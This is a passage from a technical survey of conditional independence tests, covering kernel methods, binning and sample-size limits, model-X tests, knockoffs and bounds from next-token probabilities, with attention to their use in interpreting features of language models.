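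Estimating the embeddings also requires a smoothness assumption, but a relatively weak one. If X almost exactly equals F, the distributions of X at F = 0.50 and F = 0.51 may hardly overlap, so exchanging X values between two such texts is risky. But with a kernel width of 0.1, the embeddings of these distributions are only about 0.1 apart, compared with 1.4 for completely dissimilar values. A regression can learn such a gradual change from far fewer texts.

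### The width of the kernel on F

Until recently, researchers usually reused the kernel from one of the regressions to compare the features in the final sum. He and colleagues show that this can be a poor choice with an example in which F is a standard normal variable and

X = cos(F) + 0.1·ε and Y = exp(F) + 0.1·ξ

The noise terms ε and ξ are standard normal. They are independent under the null hypothesis and have correlation sin(βF) under the alternative. The average covariance is zero in both cases, so the GCM can't detect the dependence. With φ(X) = X and φ(Y) = Y, and a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ on F, the exact value under the alternative is

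KCI = ½ · 0.1⁴ · e^(−β²) · √( ℓ²/(ℓ²+2) ) · ( e^(2β²/(ℓ²+2)) − 1 )

For β = 3, KCI is largest at a width of about 0.35, roughly a sixth of the sine's period. It falls to a fifth of this maximum at a width of 1 and to about one seventieth at a width of 2, because the kernel then combines texts whose covariances have opposite signs. A kernel that is too narrow also fails, because hardly any pairs of texts count as similar. This problem gets much worse with more features. If the features are independent standard normal variables, the average similarity between two texts at width 1 is 0.58 with one feature but only 0.00002 with twenty.

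He and colleagues choose the width that maximises the estimated ratio of KCI to its standard deviation on the training data, and run the test on separate data. This worked well when X and Y were dependent. For β = 3, KCI often missed the dependence with the usual kernel but seldom did with the selected width.

But the selection can also increase false rejections. He and colleagues ran the test 500 times on 200 observations under the null hypothesis, after training the regressions on either 200 or 1,000 other observations. The false rejection rate stayed close to 5% at every width with 1,000 training observations, but with 200 it rose sharply at some widths, and the selection tended to favour those widths. The regression errors in X and Y vary together as F changes, and a width that suits this pattern makes the errors look like strong dependence. Selecting the width on separate data doesn't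 prevent this, because the same inaccurate regressions produce the residuals in both datasets.

*Practical Kernel Selection for Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar, independently developed method that also tunes the kernels on X and Y. Its test makes fewer false rejections but misses more dependence, which He and colleagues attribute to the gamma approximation.

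### How regression errors cause false rejections

Let Δ_X(F) and Δ_Y(F) be the errors in the two estimated embeddings. If X and Y are independent given F and we estimate the embeddings on separate texts, the average of KCI_n over test samples is

E[ k(F,F′) · ⟨Δ_X(F), Δ_X(F′)⟩ · ⟨Δ_Y(F), Δ_Y(F′)⟩ ]

instead of zero. This bias is a squared length, so it can't be negative. In the GCM, errors with the same sign on some texts can cancel errors with opposite signs on others. KCI squares the errors' combined effect for each function it checks, so the bias always makes the data look more dependent.

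The two regressions in the "court" and "judge" corpus were both off by 10 percentage points in the same direction. With φ(X) = X, φ(Y) = Y and a constant kernel on F, the product of the two errors is 0.01 for every text, so the bias is 0.01², or 0.0001. The 5% threshold is about 0.00008 for 1,000 texts and 0.000008 for 10,000. If the errors stay the same as the test sample grows, the threshold eventually falls far below the bias, and rejection becomes almost certain. The bias must therefore shrink faster than 1/n. Regression error also makes KCI_n vary more than the threshold accounts for, and this extra variation must shrink too.

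For a Gaussian kernel on F, the bias is at most the product of the two embeddings' mean squared errors, so it is small enough if this product shrinks faster than 1/n. This is the same condition as for the GCM, but it is harder to meet here because the regressions have to predict whole embeddings. According to Pogodin and colleagues (2024), the error of kernel ridge regression falls at best like m^(−1/4) for m training texts. Both mean squared errors then fall like m^(−1/2) and their product like 1/m, so the training set has to be much larger than the test set. Their proof that the wild bootstrap is valid with estimated embeddings requires m to grow faster than n² even in the most favourable case. This may be stricter than necessary, since 1,000 training observations were enough for 200 test observations in the experiment with the sine.

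Training the regressions on texts outside the test sample prevents them from fitting its noise. But it doesn't remove the bias, because Δ_X and Δ_Y are still functions of the same features. Even if we train the two regressions on different texts, both may smooth over curvature at the same values of F.

He and colleagues tested how much this overlap matters using three features, 200 training observations and 200 test observations. In one scenario, the means of X and Y and the correlation between their noise terms all depended on the same feature. In the other, each depended on a different feature. At a nominal level of 5%, the error rates over 100 runs were:

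| Scenario | False rejections (type I) | Missed dependence (type II) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 21% | 0% |
| Three separate features | 10% | 8% |

The false rejection rates have standard errors of about 4 and 3 percentage points because there were so few runs, but the first rate is still far above 5%. The perfect detection in the first row is also weaker evidence of the test's power, because a test that rejects too easily will detect more dependence too. Unfortunately, the first scenario is more relevant to interpretability. A feature that explains why two passages are related must influence both, so the errors in predicting the two passages from that feature are likely to overlap.

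The same paper includes an experiment with photographs from the UTKFace dataset. X is a person's age, Y is the full photograph, and F is the photograph with one region of the face hidden. The test checks whether the hidden region improves the prediction of age. Other researchers had earlier used neural networks pretrained on a large image collection as the regressions. Their p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the hidden regions were not needed. He and colleagues trained the same networks from scratch. These predicted age less accurately, and the p-values dropped for every region. We don't know which regions matter, so the pretrained networks' result could also be wrong. But both cases used the same photographs, so the difference must come from the regressions.

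### CIRCE and SplitKCI

Another version of Daudin's theorem requires only one regression. X and Y are independent given F exactly when every function u(X) is uncorrelated with every residual v(Y,F) − E[v(Y,F)|F]. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) uses this version to define the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE), which replaces the centred matrix for X with the ordinary kernel matrix.

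CIRCE is designed for training neural networks. Suppose X is a representation inside a network, and we want it to be independent of some distracting property Y given the correct answer F. X changes at every training step, so we would have to estimate μ_X again each time, and a small batch has too few examples for that. Instead, we can regress Y on F once before training starts, then add the CIRCE value to the network's loss as a penalty.

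However, CIRCE makes a worse test than KCI. Its bias contains μ_X, whereas KCI's contains only the error Δ_X, so CIRCE's bias is large whenever F strongly influences X. In a simulation by Pogodin and colleagues (2024), CIRCE reached the 5% level only when the regression for Y had 1,000 training observations, and with that many it missed real dependence about 90% of the time.

The same paper proposes SplitKCI, which trains two estimates of μ_X on separate halves of the training data. To compare texts i and j, it uses the first estimate for one and the second for the other. The random errors of the two estimates are independent, so their products average to zero. The systematic error from the ridge penalty remains because it affects both estimates. Halving the data for each estimate less than doubles the bound on this remaining bias, because ridge regression improves slowly with more data.

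SplitKCI can also use extra texts for which only Y and F are available. This could help in interpretability when X is a label that people assign by hand and Y is a model output, since Y and F are easy to compute for many more texts. The regression for X can use a simpler kernel, because the statistic can detect any dependence even if only the regression for Y is accurate.

SplitKCI generally made fewer false rejections than KCI but had slightly lower power. In the hardest simulation, with 40 features and 200 test observations, both tests still rejected too often, though they did much better than the GCM. Both kept false rejections to the 5% level on car insurance data in which the researchers had shuffled prices among drivers of similar risk to make the null hypothesis true. But on that data the tests conditioned only on a driver's risk, which is much easier than conditioning on dozens of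 features.

### The generalised kernel covariance measure

In *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026) drop the requirement to use ridge regression. Their test allows any method that can predict embeddings, and they recommend random forests, which often work well without tuning. A forest predicts φ(X) by averaging the embeddings of training texts that its decision trees group with the new text. The test has uniform level over any class of null distributions on which the regressions uniformly meet the same product-of-errors condition and some technical conditions. Bergen and colleagues have not yet identified families of distributions that provably satisfy these conditions.

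The experiments compared the new test with the GCM, its extensions and several kernel tests, using seven features and 500 to 2,000 observations. In three of the four null settings, the random-forest version of the new test rejected about 5% of the time, while every other test rejected too often in several settings or sample sizes. In the fourth, where X and Y both followed the same rapid sine wave in one feature, the new test approached the 5% level as the sample grew, but most of the others kept rejecting even with 2,000 observations. The new test had below-average power against a weak linear effect and matched or beat all the others against two nonlinear ones. The main comparison used ridge regression with default settings, so part of the advantage may come from the lack of tuning.

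To limit false rejections, Bergen and colleagues leave out the kernel on F, so their test checks only whether the covariance between each function of X and each function of Y is zero on average over F. The test can still detect dependence when, for instance, the correlation is +1/2 for positive F and −1/2 for negative F, because X² and Y² have a positive covariance in both cases.

But if X and Y take only two values each, using other functions of X and of Y doesn't help. So the generalised kernel covariance measure, like the GCM, misses the dependence between two paragraphs given the feature that fires when they agree, at any sample size. KCI can detect this dependence because its kernel on F gives more weight to pairs of texts with the same feature value.

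## How many samples are needed

Kernel tests compare texts with similar features. A cruder method is to sort the texts into bins by their value of F and test for independence within each bin. Researchers have worked out how many texts binning needs and how many any other test would need under the same assumption.

### Binning a single feature

The assumption is that the joint distribution of X and Y changes by at most L per unit of F. Texts in a narrow bin then have nearly the same distribution, so we can treat them almost as if they shared one value of F. Neykov and colleagues turn this into a test for a feature between 0 and 1 and observations that take a few values each:

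1. Divide the range of F into about n^(2/5) equal bins. For 10,000 texts this makes 40 bins, with about 250 texts in each if the texts spread evenly over the range.
2. In every bin with at least four texts, estimate the squared distance from independence, Σ (p(x,y) − p(x)p(y))². Two texts i and j give an unbiased estimate of p(x,y) − p(x)p(y): count 1 if text i has both X = x and Y = y, and subtract 1 if text i has X = x and text j has Y = y. Multiplying this by the same estimate from two other texts gives an unbiased estimate of the square.
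3. Weight each bin's estimate by its number of texts and add them up.
4. Reject conditional independence if the total exceeds a threshold proportional to the square root of the number of bins, which is the typical size of the noise under the null hypothesis.

Wide bins can cause false rejections. Suppose the probabilities of "court" and "judge" both rise steadily from 20% to 80% as F goes from 0 to 1, and the words are independent given F. In a single bin they have a covariance of 0.03, which is 12 standard errors in a sample of 10,000 texts. With two bins, the average covariance within a bin is 0.0075, or 3.3 standard errors. With ten bins it is 0.0003, or 0.14 standard errors.

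Wide bins can also hide a real dependence, just as a wide kernel on F can, but narrow bins contain fewer texts and give noisier estimates. To find the best width h, suppose that the true distribution is at distance ε from conditional independence. The total in step 3 is then about nε², and the noise is about √(1/h). Averaging within a bin can remove a dependence of up to about Lh, so h should be at most about ε. If we set h = ε and require nε² to match the noise, we get ε = n^(−2/5), or n^(2/5) bins.

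### The critical radius

The critical radius, n^(−2/5), is the smallest distance ε from conditional independence at which some test is reliable. Neykov and colleagues count a test as reliable if its worst false rejection rate over all smooth null distributions, plus its worst miss rate over all smooth distributions at least ε from the null hypothesis, is at most 1/3.

They proved the following rates for one feature, leaving out constant factors:

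| Observations | Critical radius | Texts needed to detect distance ε |
|---|---|---|
| A few values each | n^(−2/5) | ε^(−5/2) |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ values | (ℓ₁ℓ₂)^(1/5) · n^(−2/5) | √(ℓ₁ℓ₂) · ε^(−5/2) |
| Continuous, with smoothness s | n^(−2s/(5s+2)) | ε^(−(5s+2)/(2s)) |

In the second row, the known test achieves the rate only if neither observation can take too many values relative to the sample size. In the third row, s is roughly the number of derivatives that the joint density of X and Y has. At ε = 0.1, testing takes about 320 texts if the observations have only a few possible values, and about 3,200 if they are continuous with s = 1.

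Neykov and colleagues prove that no test can do better by constructing distributions in which the dependence between X and Y has a random sign in each small interval of F. These are smooth versions of the earlier example where XY equals a binary digit of F. The smoothness assumption prevents the intervals from being arbitrarily narrow, so a large enough sample contains several texts from the same interval.

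A test that controls both errors can also verify approximate independence, since it rarely accepts a distribution at distance ε or more from independence. But it guarantees nothing for distances between zero and ε, so a feature that leaves a tolerably small dependence may fail the test. Neykov and colleagues note that distinguishing nearly independent distributions from clearly dependent ones is a harder statistical problem.

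The smoothness assumption can be too strict for continuous observations. If X is an exact copy of F, even a small change in F moves the distribution of X by the maximum total variation distance. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so a small change in F gives a small distance. When distance from the null hypothesis is also measured this way, the critical radius is about n^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, so detecting a distance of 0.1 takes on the order of 100,000 texts.

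### Shuffling within bins

The threshold in step 4 contains a constant that the theory doesn't specify. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) avoids this constant by shuffling the X values within each bin, as in the permutation test for discrete features. The shuffles are only approximately valid, because binning can create a slight dependence.

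The required bin width h depends on how we measure smoothness. If the distributions of X and Y each change by at most L per unit of F in total variation distance, the false rejection rate is at most α + C·√n·L·h, where C is a constant. A stricter condition uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, and gives a bound of α + C·√n·L²·h². With 10,000 texts, and ignoring constants, h has to be well below 0.01 under the first condition but only well below 0.1 under the second. The 40 bins that give the best power are 0.025 wide, which is narrow enough only under the second condition.

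Both limits tighten as n grows, because a test with more samples can detect the small dependence that binning creates. Kim and colleagues also show that the limits cannot be loosened, because with wider bins some local permutation test rejects some smooth null distribution almost every time in large samples. They suggest using two sets of bins, shuffling within narrow bins but computing the test statistic over wide ones. This controls the false rejection rate for more distributions and, under some regularity conditions, preserves power up to a constant factor.

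If F is unevenly distributed, some fixed bins will be crowded and others empty. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lets the researcher choose the bins after seeing the values of F, but not those of X or Y. For one feature, we can sort the texts by F and pair neighbours. We then score how well the pairs fit a predicted pattern, for instance that the larger X goes with the larger Y, and compare this score with the scores after randomly swapping X values within pairs.

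Chen and colleagues prove that using pairs loses at most a constant amount of power compared with the best possible test against a known alternative, provided the joint distribution changes smoothly with F. To verify independence, however, we have to rule out dependences that nobody has thought to bet on.

### Monotonicity instead of smoothness

Sometimes we know the direction of a feature's effect better than its rate. For example, we might be confident that a stronger legal feature never makes the word "court" less likely. The test in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2026) needs only this kind of assumption, that for every x, the probability that X ≥ x does not fall as F rises. It doesn't require us to choose L or a bin width.

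Their test pairs texts so that the second text in each pair has at least as high a value of F as the first. The researcher can use F and Y to choose the pairs, but not X. A good choice is to pair a text that contains "judge" with one that doesn't but has a slightly stronger legal feature. If F explains the dependence, "court" should be at least as common in the second texts as in the first. The test takes the number of pairs where only the first text contains "court", subtracts the number where only the second does, and compares this difference with the differences after randomly swapping X within pairs. It has level α at every sample size, because monotonicity can only lower the real difference relative to the swapped ones.

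With several features, one option is to require the second text to have at least as high a value as the first on every feature. If the d features are continuous and independent, two random texts can be ordered this way with probability 2^(1−d), which is 1 in 512 for ten features and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Assuming monotonicity doesn't make independence verifiable. For example, XY can equal a late binary digit of F while X is a fair coin flip at every value of F. Monotonicity then holds, but the test will almost certainly miss the dependence between X and Y.

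### One, ten and a hundred features

Suppose we can tolerate a total variation distance of 0.1 from conditional independence. If X and Y are balanced and two-valued, this roughly corresponds to the case where, at every value of F, Y = 1 in 60% of texts with X = 1 and 40% of texts with X = 0. X and Y then share about 0.03 bits of information given F.

For d continuous features and observations with a few values, Neykov and colleagues prove that the critical radius is at least of order n^(−2/(4+d)). Solving for n gives

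n ≈ ε^(−(4+d)/2) = (1/ε²) · √( (1/ε)^d )

The expression under the root is the number of bins of width ε. The square root appears because texts start to share bins once n is around the square root of the number of bins.

If each feature is simply on or off, the bins are the possible combinations of features, called strata, such as the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty features. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, found the number of texts needed for two-valued observations and m strata, up to a constant factor:

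n ≈ max( m^(1/2)/ε², min( m^(7/8)/ε, m^(6/7)/ε^(8/7) ) )

Their test also estimates a squared covariance in every stratum with at least four texts. Kim and colleagues prove that shuffling within strata achieves the same rate. With ε = 0.1 and all constants dropped, the two formulas give:

| Number of features | Texts needed, continuous features | Texts needed, on/off features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 140 |
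| 10 | 10 million | 4,300 |
| 20 | 10¹² | 1.9 million |
| 100 | 10⁵² | 9 × 10²⁶ |

The figures for continuous features show only how the requirement grows. Neykov and colleagues use a distance twice as large as total variation, and correcting for that alone would lower 10⁵² to about 10³⁶. The constant in their proof also shrinks exponentially with d. But they have tests that achieve the rate only for one or two features, so the requirement for more features could be higher than the rate suggests.

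The constant in the last column doesn't depend on the number of features. These figures are also a more reliable lower limit for continuous features. If each feature is nearly always close to 0 or 1, neighbouring strata are about one unit apart. The smoothness assumption with L slightly above 2 then allows X and Y to have any distribution in each stratum, so the problem is no easier than with on/off features.

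With 10,000 texts spread evenly over the strata of twenty features, we would expect only 0.0004 strata to contain four texts. But sparse features are much easier to test. Suppose each of the twenty features fires independently in 5% of texts. The 211 strata with at most two active features contain 92% of the texts. The other strata add less than 0.04 to the total variation distance, even if X determines Y in all of them. We can therefore test the 211 common strata with a tolerance of about 0.06, which takes roughly 4,000 texts by the same formula.

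### Does low intrinsic dimension help?

A layer's activations may vary in fewer directions than the layer has units. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer in networks trained to classify images. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary locally, and it was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units in the layer.

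If the texts lie near a surface of low dimension, most bins are empty and the dimension of the surface should replace d in the formula. Pairing neighbouring texts benefits from the lower dimension automatically. However, an intrinsic dimension of 20 still requires 10¹² texts. If 64 of an autoencoder's features are active at once, the intrinsic dimension could be as high as 64, even among texts with the same active features. Estimates of intrinsic dimension also don't measure how quickly X and Y change along the surface, so we still have to assume a value for L.

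Without such a surface, pairing doesn't help much. If 10,000 texts are spread evenly over a hundred features, a text's nearest neighbour is typically about three quarters as far away as a random text.

### Measuring the remaining dependence in bits

*Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies how many samples we need to distinguish I(X;Y|F) = 0 from I(X;Y|F) ≥ ε when all the variables are discrete. The test makes examples of conditionally independent data by combining the X of one text with the Y of another that has the same F. It then compares these examples with the real texts.

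For twenty on/off features and two-valued observations, the bound from Seyfried and colleagues gives about 6 million texts for a threshold of 0.03 bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is more than the 1.9 million needed for a total variation distance of 0.1, because much of the information can come from rare strata. If X determines Y in 3% of texts and the two are independent in the rest, I(X;Y|F) can be 0.03 bits although the total variation distance is at most 0.015. Seyfried and colleagues conjecture that no test can improve on their bound, but they have proved this only for some ranges of ε and of the numbers of values.

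The simplest way to estimate I(X;Y|F) is to put the observed frequencies into its formula. This makes independent observations look dependent, because chance differences within each stratum count as information. For two-valued observations, m strata and n samples, the average error is about m/(2n·ln 2) bits. With ten on/off features and 10,000 texts, that is about 0.07 bits, compared with the 0.096 bits that "court" and "judge" shared before conditioning.

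For continuous variables, researchers often use nearest neighbours. For each text, the estimator finds the distance r to the k-th nearest text, taking the largest difference in any coordinate of X, Y or F. It then counts the texts within r when it compares only F, only X and F, or only Y and F. The estimate is approximately the average of

log₂ [ k · n_F / ( n_XF · n_YF ) ]

where n_F, n_XF and n_YF are the three counts. If F has many dimensions, differences in F almost always determine r. Comparing X and Y as well then excludes hardly any texts, so all three counts are close to k and the estimate is close to zero, however strong the dependence. For someone hoping to verify independence, this is the worst kind of error.

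Neural estimators replace the counts with trained networks. One method trains a network to predict Y from F and another to predict Y from F and X, then subtracts the second network's average loss from the first's. With ideal networks, the difference would be I(X;Y|F). But real networks have a higher loss than ideal ones, so the difference may be too high or too low.

Other neural estimators compute a lower bound on the information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution cannot exceed the order of log n, where n is the number of samples. The long list of texts in the proof of the impossibility theorem shows why. A sample of 10,000 texts from a list of five billion looks like a sample from the original distribution, but when texts are drawn from the list,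 two observations can share at most log₂ of its length, or 32 bits. A lower bound that is valid for the list can therefore rarely exceed 32 bits, even if the original passages share hundreds.

The limit for I(X;Y|F) is stricter. If F is continuous, X and Y are independent given F within the list, so a lower bound valid for all distributions must nearly always be zero. Upper bounds are no easier, as the example with late digits showed. Useful bounds in either direction require assumptions about the distribution or additional information, such as a model's exact output probabilities.

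### Information available to a class of predictors

We can measure something weaker with far fewer texts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Its conditional form is

I_V(X→Y|F) = H_V(Y|F) − H_V(Y|X,F)

where H_V is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves on the whole population. This V-information is the amount by which X improves the best prediction of Y that V can make from F. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals I(X;Y|F).

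The number of texts needed depends on the complexity of the predictor family V rather than on the number of bins. Estimating the 100 coefficients of a logistic regression from 10,000 texts adds only about 0.007 bits to its average loss. If the difference in loss between the two predictors has a standard deviation of one bit, another 10,000 texts are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.02 bits. V-information also suits questions about a specific system that uses the features. If a monitoring system can only run linear classifiers, it may not matter that a more complex predictor could extract more information from X.

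However, V-information can be zero when X and Y are strongly dependent given F. Let F be the feature that fires when two paragraphs agree about a proposal. A logistic regression adds up separate contributions from X and F, but Y depends on their combination, so its best prediction is always 50%. I_V is therefore zero, although X determines Y once F is known. Adding the product of X and F as an input raises I_V to one bit.

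V-information can also be positive when F explains all the dependence between X and Y. Suppose F is symmetric around zero, and X and Y are noisy measurements of whether its magnitude is large. If their noise is independent, X and Y are independent given F. But a logistic regression on F can't predict Y, because large positive and large negative values of F have the same effect on Y. Adding X improves the prediction, even though F already contains all the information about Y that X provides.

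Unlike I(X;Y|F), V-information depends on which observation we predict from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable relies on properties of ordinary information that V-information may not have. A low V-information therefore doesn't guarantee that a person's concept is a function of the network's features, even if the concept is redundant.

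## When the conditional distribution is known

Kernel and binning tests need so many texts because they have to estimate how X and Y vary with F. The model-X setting assumes that we already know the exact distribution of X given F, while Y may depend on F in any way. Geneticists are often close to this setting. They have many genomes but know the disease status for only a few, so they can estimate how one genetic variant depends on the others much better than they can estimate how the disease depends on the variants.

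### Redrawing X

*Panning for Gold* (2016) proposed the conditional randomization test for this setting. It works like the permutation test, except that it redraws X instead of shuffling it:

1. Choose a statistic that tends to be large when X and Y are dependent given F, and compute it on the real data.
2. For each text, draw a new X from p(x|f), where f is that text's value of F. Ignore the real X and Y while doing this. Compute the statistic with the new X values and the real values of Y and F.
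3. Repeat step 2 M times, and compute the p-value as in the permutation test.

If X and Y are independent given F, then X still has the distribution p(x|f) when we know Y as well as F. The real X values and each redrawn set are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the ranking argument for shuffles also applies. The test has level α at every sample size, for any number of features, whether or not they are continuous.

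In the "court" and "judge" corpus, suppose we know that "court" appears in 80% of legal texts and 20% of the others. Both words occur in 340 of the 1,000 texts. If we redraw X, the number of texts with both words averages 340, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the test doesn't reject conditional independence.

Sutherland notes that in the model-X setting some tests have level α at every sample size and eventually detect every alternative. For example, we can mix real triples with triples whose X we have redrawn from its known distribution given F, then test whether a triple is independent of its label, "real" or "redrawn". This is an ordinary independence test with no conditioning. Sutherland's result doesn't contradict Shah and Peters's theorem, because their proof encodes X in the late digits of F, which changes the distribution of X given F, and here we know that distribution.

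But knowing this distribution doesn't let us certify independence, because the test still misses the dependence when XY equals a late digit of F.

### When we have to learn the distribution

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that if the assumed distribution is wrong, the type I error is at most α plus the total variation distance between the assumed and true joint distributions of the n X values. For the worst choice of statistic and level, the type I error of the conditional randomization test gets arbitrarily close to this bound as M grows.

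If we wrongly assumed 70% and 30% in the corpus, the redrawn counts would average 310 with a standard deviation of about 10. The real count of 340 would then give a p-value of about 0.002, although F explains all the dependence. We can prevent this error by subtracting from Y its correct conditional mean, 80% or 20%, and using the sum of the products of X and this residual as the statistic. The sum is zero for the real data and averages zero for the redrawn data, even when the percentages for X are wrong.

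Berrett and colleagues' own test, the conditional permutation test, redraws only the order of the observed X values. Starting from the real order, it repeatedly pairs up texts at random and swaps the X values of texts i and j with odds

p(xⱼ|fᵢ) · p(xᵢ|fⱼ) : p(xᵢ|fᵢ) · p(xⱼ|fⱼ)

The test remains exact if the error in p(x|f) multiplies it by a function of x alone and a function of f alone, because these factors cancel.

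We can learn p(x|f) from extra texts for which we have X and F but not Y. Berrett and colleagues show that if k parameters describe the distribution, a test on n texts that uses N extra texts to learn it typically has an excess error of order √(nk/N). Ignoring constants, a test on 1,000 texts with 21 parameters would need about 200 million extra texts to keep this bound at 1%.

More flexible methods use generative networks, which learn to produce new samples of X for a given F. *Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The paper proves that the type I error approaches α if N grows much faster than a certain power of n. With twenty features, a one-dimensional X and a density with about two derivatives, the exponent is 12.5, so 500 test texts would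 require more than 10³³ extra ones. But in the paper's simulations, 500 extra observations kept false rejections close to 5% with 10 to 100 features. The theory covers the worst density of a given smoothness, and the simulated relations were much simpler. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) uses a similar network and also proves only an asymptotic bound.

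Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing*, try to increase N by borrowing data from related sources. They point out that the bound we get by adding up the errors for individual texts requires an average error below order 1/n, while even a regular parametric estimator typically reaches only 1/√n. An average error that small is sufficient but not necessary. On simulated data, their test's false rejection rate was generally close to 5%, but each rate came from only 100 runs, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

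They also applied the test to measurements of proteins in human immune cells, using 50 cases where a reference causal graph implies conditional independence and 40 where it doesn't. Their test had the best overall score of those compared. It classified 48 of the 50 independent cases correctly, but it also classified 17 of the 40 dependent cases as independent, a count inferred from its published precision. If the reference graph is right, about a quarter of the cases it classified as independent were therefore dependent.

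Another approach is to learn both conditional distributions, so that an error in one matters less if the other is accurate. In *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) use samples from two generative networks to estimate the embeddings in a kernel test similar to KCI. The product of the two errors then has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is easier than the earlier requirement that a single network's error shrink that fast. In *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models*, Zhang, Yang and Shao (2026) extend the method to observations we can compare only by pairwise distances. In *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) test the weaker conditional mean independence, which takes only one generative network and an ordinary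 regression.

The 2024 paper also shows that knowing the conditional distribution exactly doesn't guarantee power. In one simulation, two binary observations agree two thirds of the time when F = 1 and one third of the time when F = 0. Two earlier tests rejected conditional independence only about 5% of the time with 1,000 observations, even with the true conditional distributions. Their statistics average over F, so the positive dependence at F = 1 and the negative dependence at F = 0 cancel, as they do in the GCM. The new test detected the dependence 92% of the time with 200 observations.

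The same paper uses the test to choose the number of features in an autoencoder for images of handwritten digits. The null hypothesis is that, once we know the features, the image gives no further information about which digit it shows. With 250 images per test, the median p-value rose above 5% at seven autoencoder features, whereas it took more than 15 principal components to reach that level. The paper recommends the smallest number of features that the test doesn't reject. But this number depends on the sample size, because a test on more images could detect a smaller loss of information.

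### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Suppose we want to know which of many features carry information about a label Y that the other features lack. We could run a conditional randomization test on each feature in turn, but that is slow. In a simulation with 600 variables and 400 observations, *Panning for Gold* needed about three years of computing time for this. It also introduced a faster method, model-X knockoffs, which took six hours:

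1. Without using Y, generate an artificial copy of every feature, called a knockoff, such that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts Y from all the features and knockoffs. For each feature, let W be its importance in the model minus the importance of its knockoff.
3. Find the smallest threshold t > 0 for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most a target such as 10%. Select the features with W ≥ t.

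If a feature is irrelevant given the others, swapping it with its knockoff does not change the joint distribution, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features have W above t. The method keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below the target.

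Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. From the 32,768 features of an autoencoder at layer 3, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and used logistic regression to predict the labels. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 of the 512 features had W at or below −0.158.

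These numbers support the 10% guarantee only if the knockoffs are right. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated covariance of the features. Such knockoffs are exact only if the features are jointly Gaussian, although the paper states that the guarantee doesn't assume normality. Sparse autoencoder features are far from Gaussian. The feature with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of inputs and zero on the rest, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping this feature with its knockoff would change the joint distribution, so W need not be equally likely to be positive or negative for irrelevant features. W was positive for 332 of the 512 features, but we can't tell how much of this comes from information about sentiment and how much from the poor match between features and knockoffs. One could check by inventing labels that depend on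 a known subset of the features and counting the false selections, but the paper reports no such check.

The method also doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters of the features are noise or spurious correlations. It may have missed weak features, and two features that both track sentiment can each be irrelevant once we know the other.

### An upper bound from next-token probabilities

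We don't have to learn the distribution of a language model's outputs. For a given prompt T, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token X from these probabilities, so we know P(X|T) exactly. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an output generated from a text carries information about some attribute beyond what the text provides. If the model receives only T and fresh random numbers, we don't need a test, because the output is independent of everything else given T.

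This differs slightly from the model-X setting, which requires P(X|F). To compute P(X|F), we would have to average P(X|T) over all prompts with the same value of F, and a sample usually contains only one such prompt. But P(X|T) is enough for an upper bound.

Let q(x|F) be any prediction of the next token that uses only the features. It could come from a small network trained on other prompts. For each prompt in the sample, compute

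KL( P(X|T) ‖ q(X|F) ) = Σ P(x|T) · ln [ P(x|T) / q(x|F) ]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. We can write the ratio as P(x|T)/P(x|F) times P(x|F)/q(x|F). Taking logarithms and averaging over prompts and tokens gives

E[ KL( P(X|T) ‖ q(X|F) ) ] = I(X;T|F) + E[ KL( P(X|F) ‖ q(X|F) ) ]

The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence is an upper bound on I(X;T|F), the information about X that F loses. If this information is zero, F is sufficient for X, meaning that it keeps all the information about X in the prompt. A poor q raises the bound but does not invalidate it.

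Now let Y be a second output, which the model generates from the same prompt in a separate run. Then X and Y are independent given T, and the chain rule for information gives

I(X;Y|F) ≤ I(X;Y,T|F) = I(X;T|F) + I(X;Y|T,F) = I(X;T|F)

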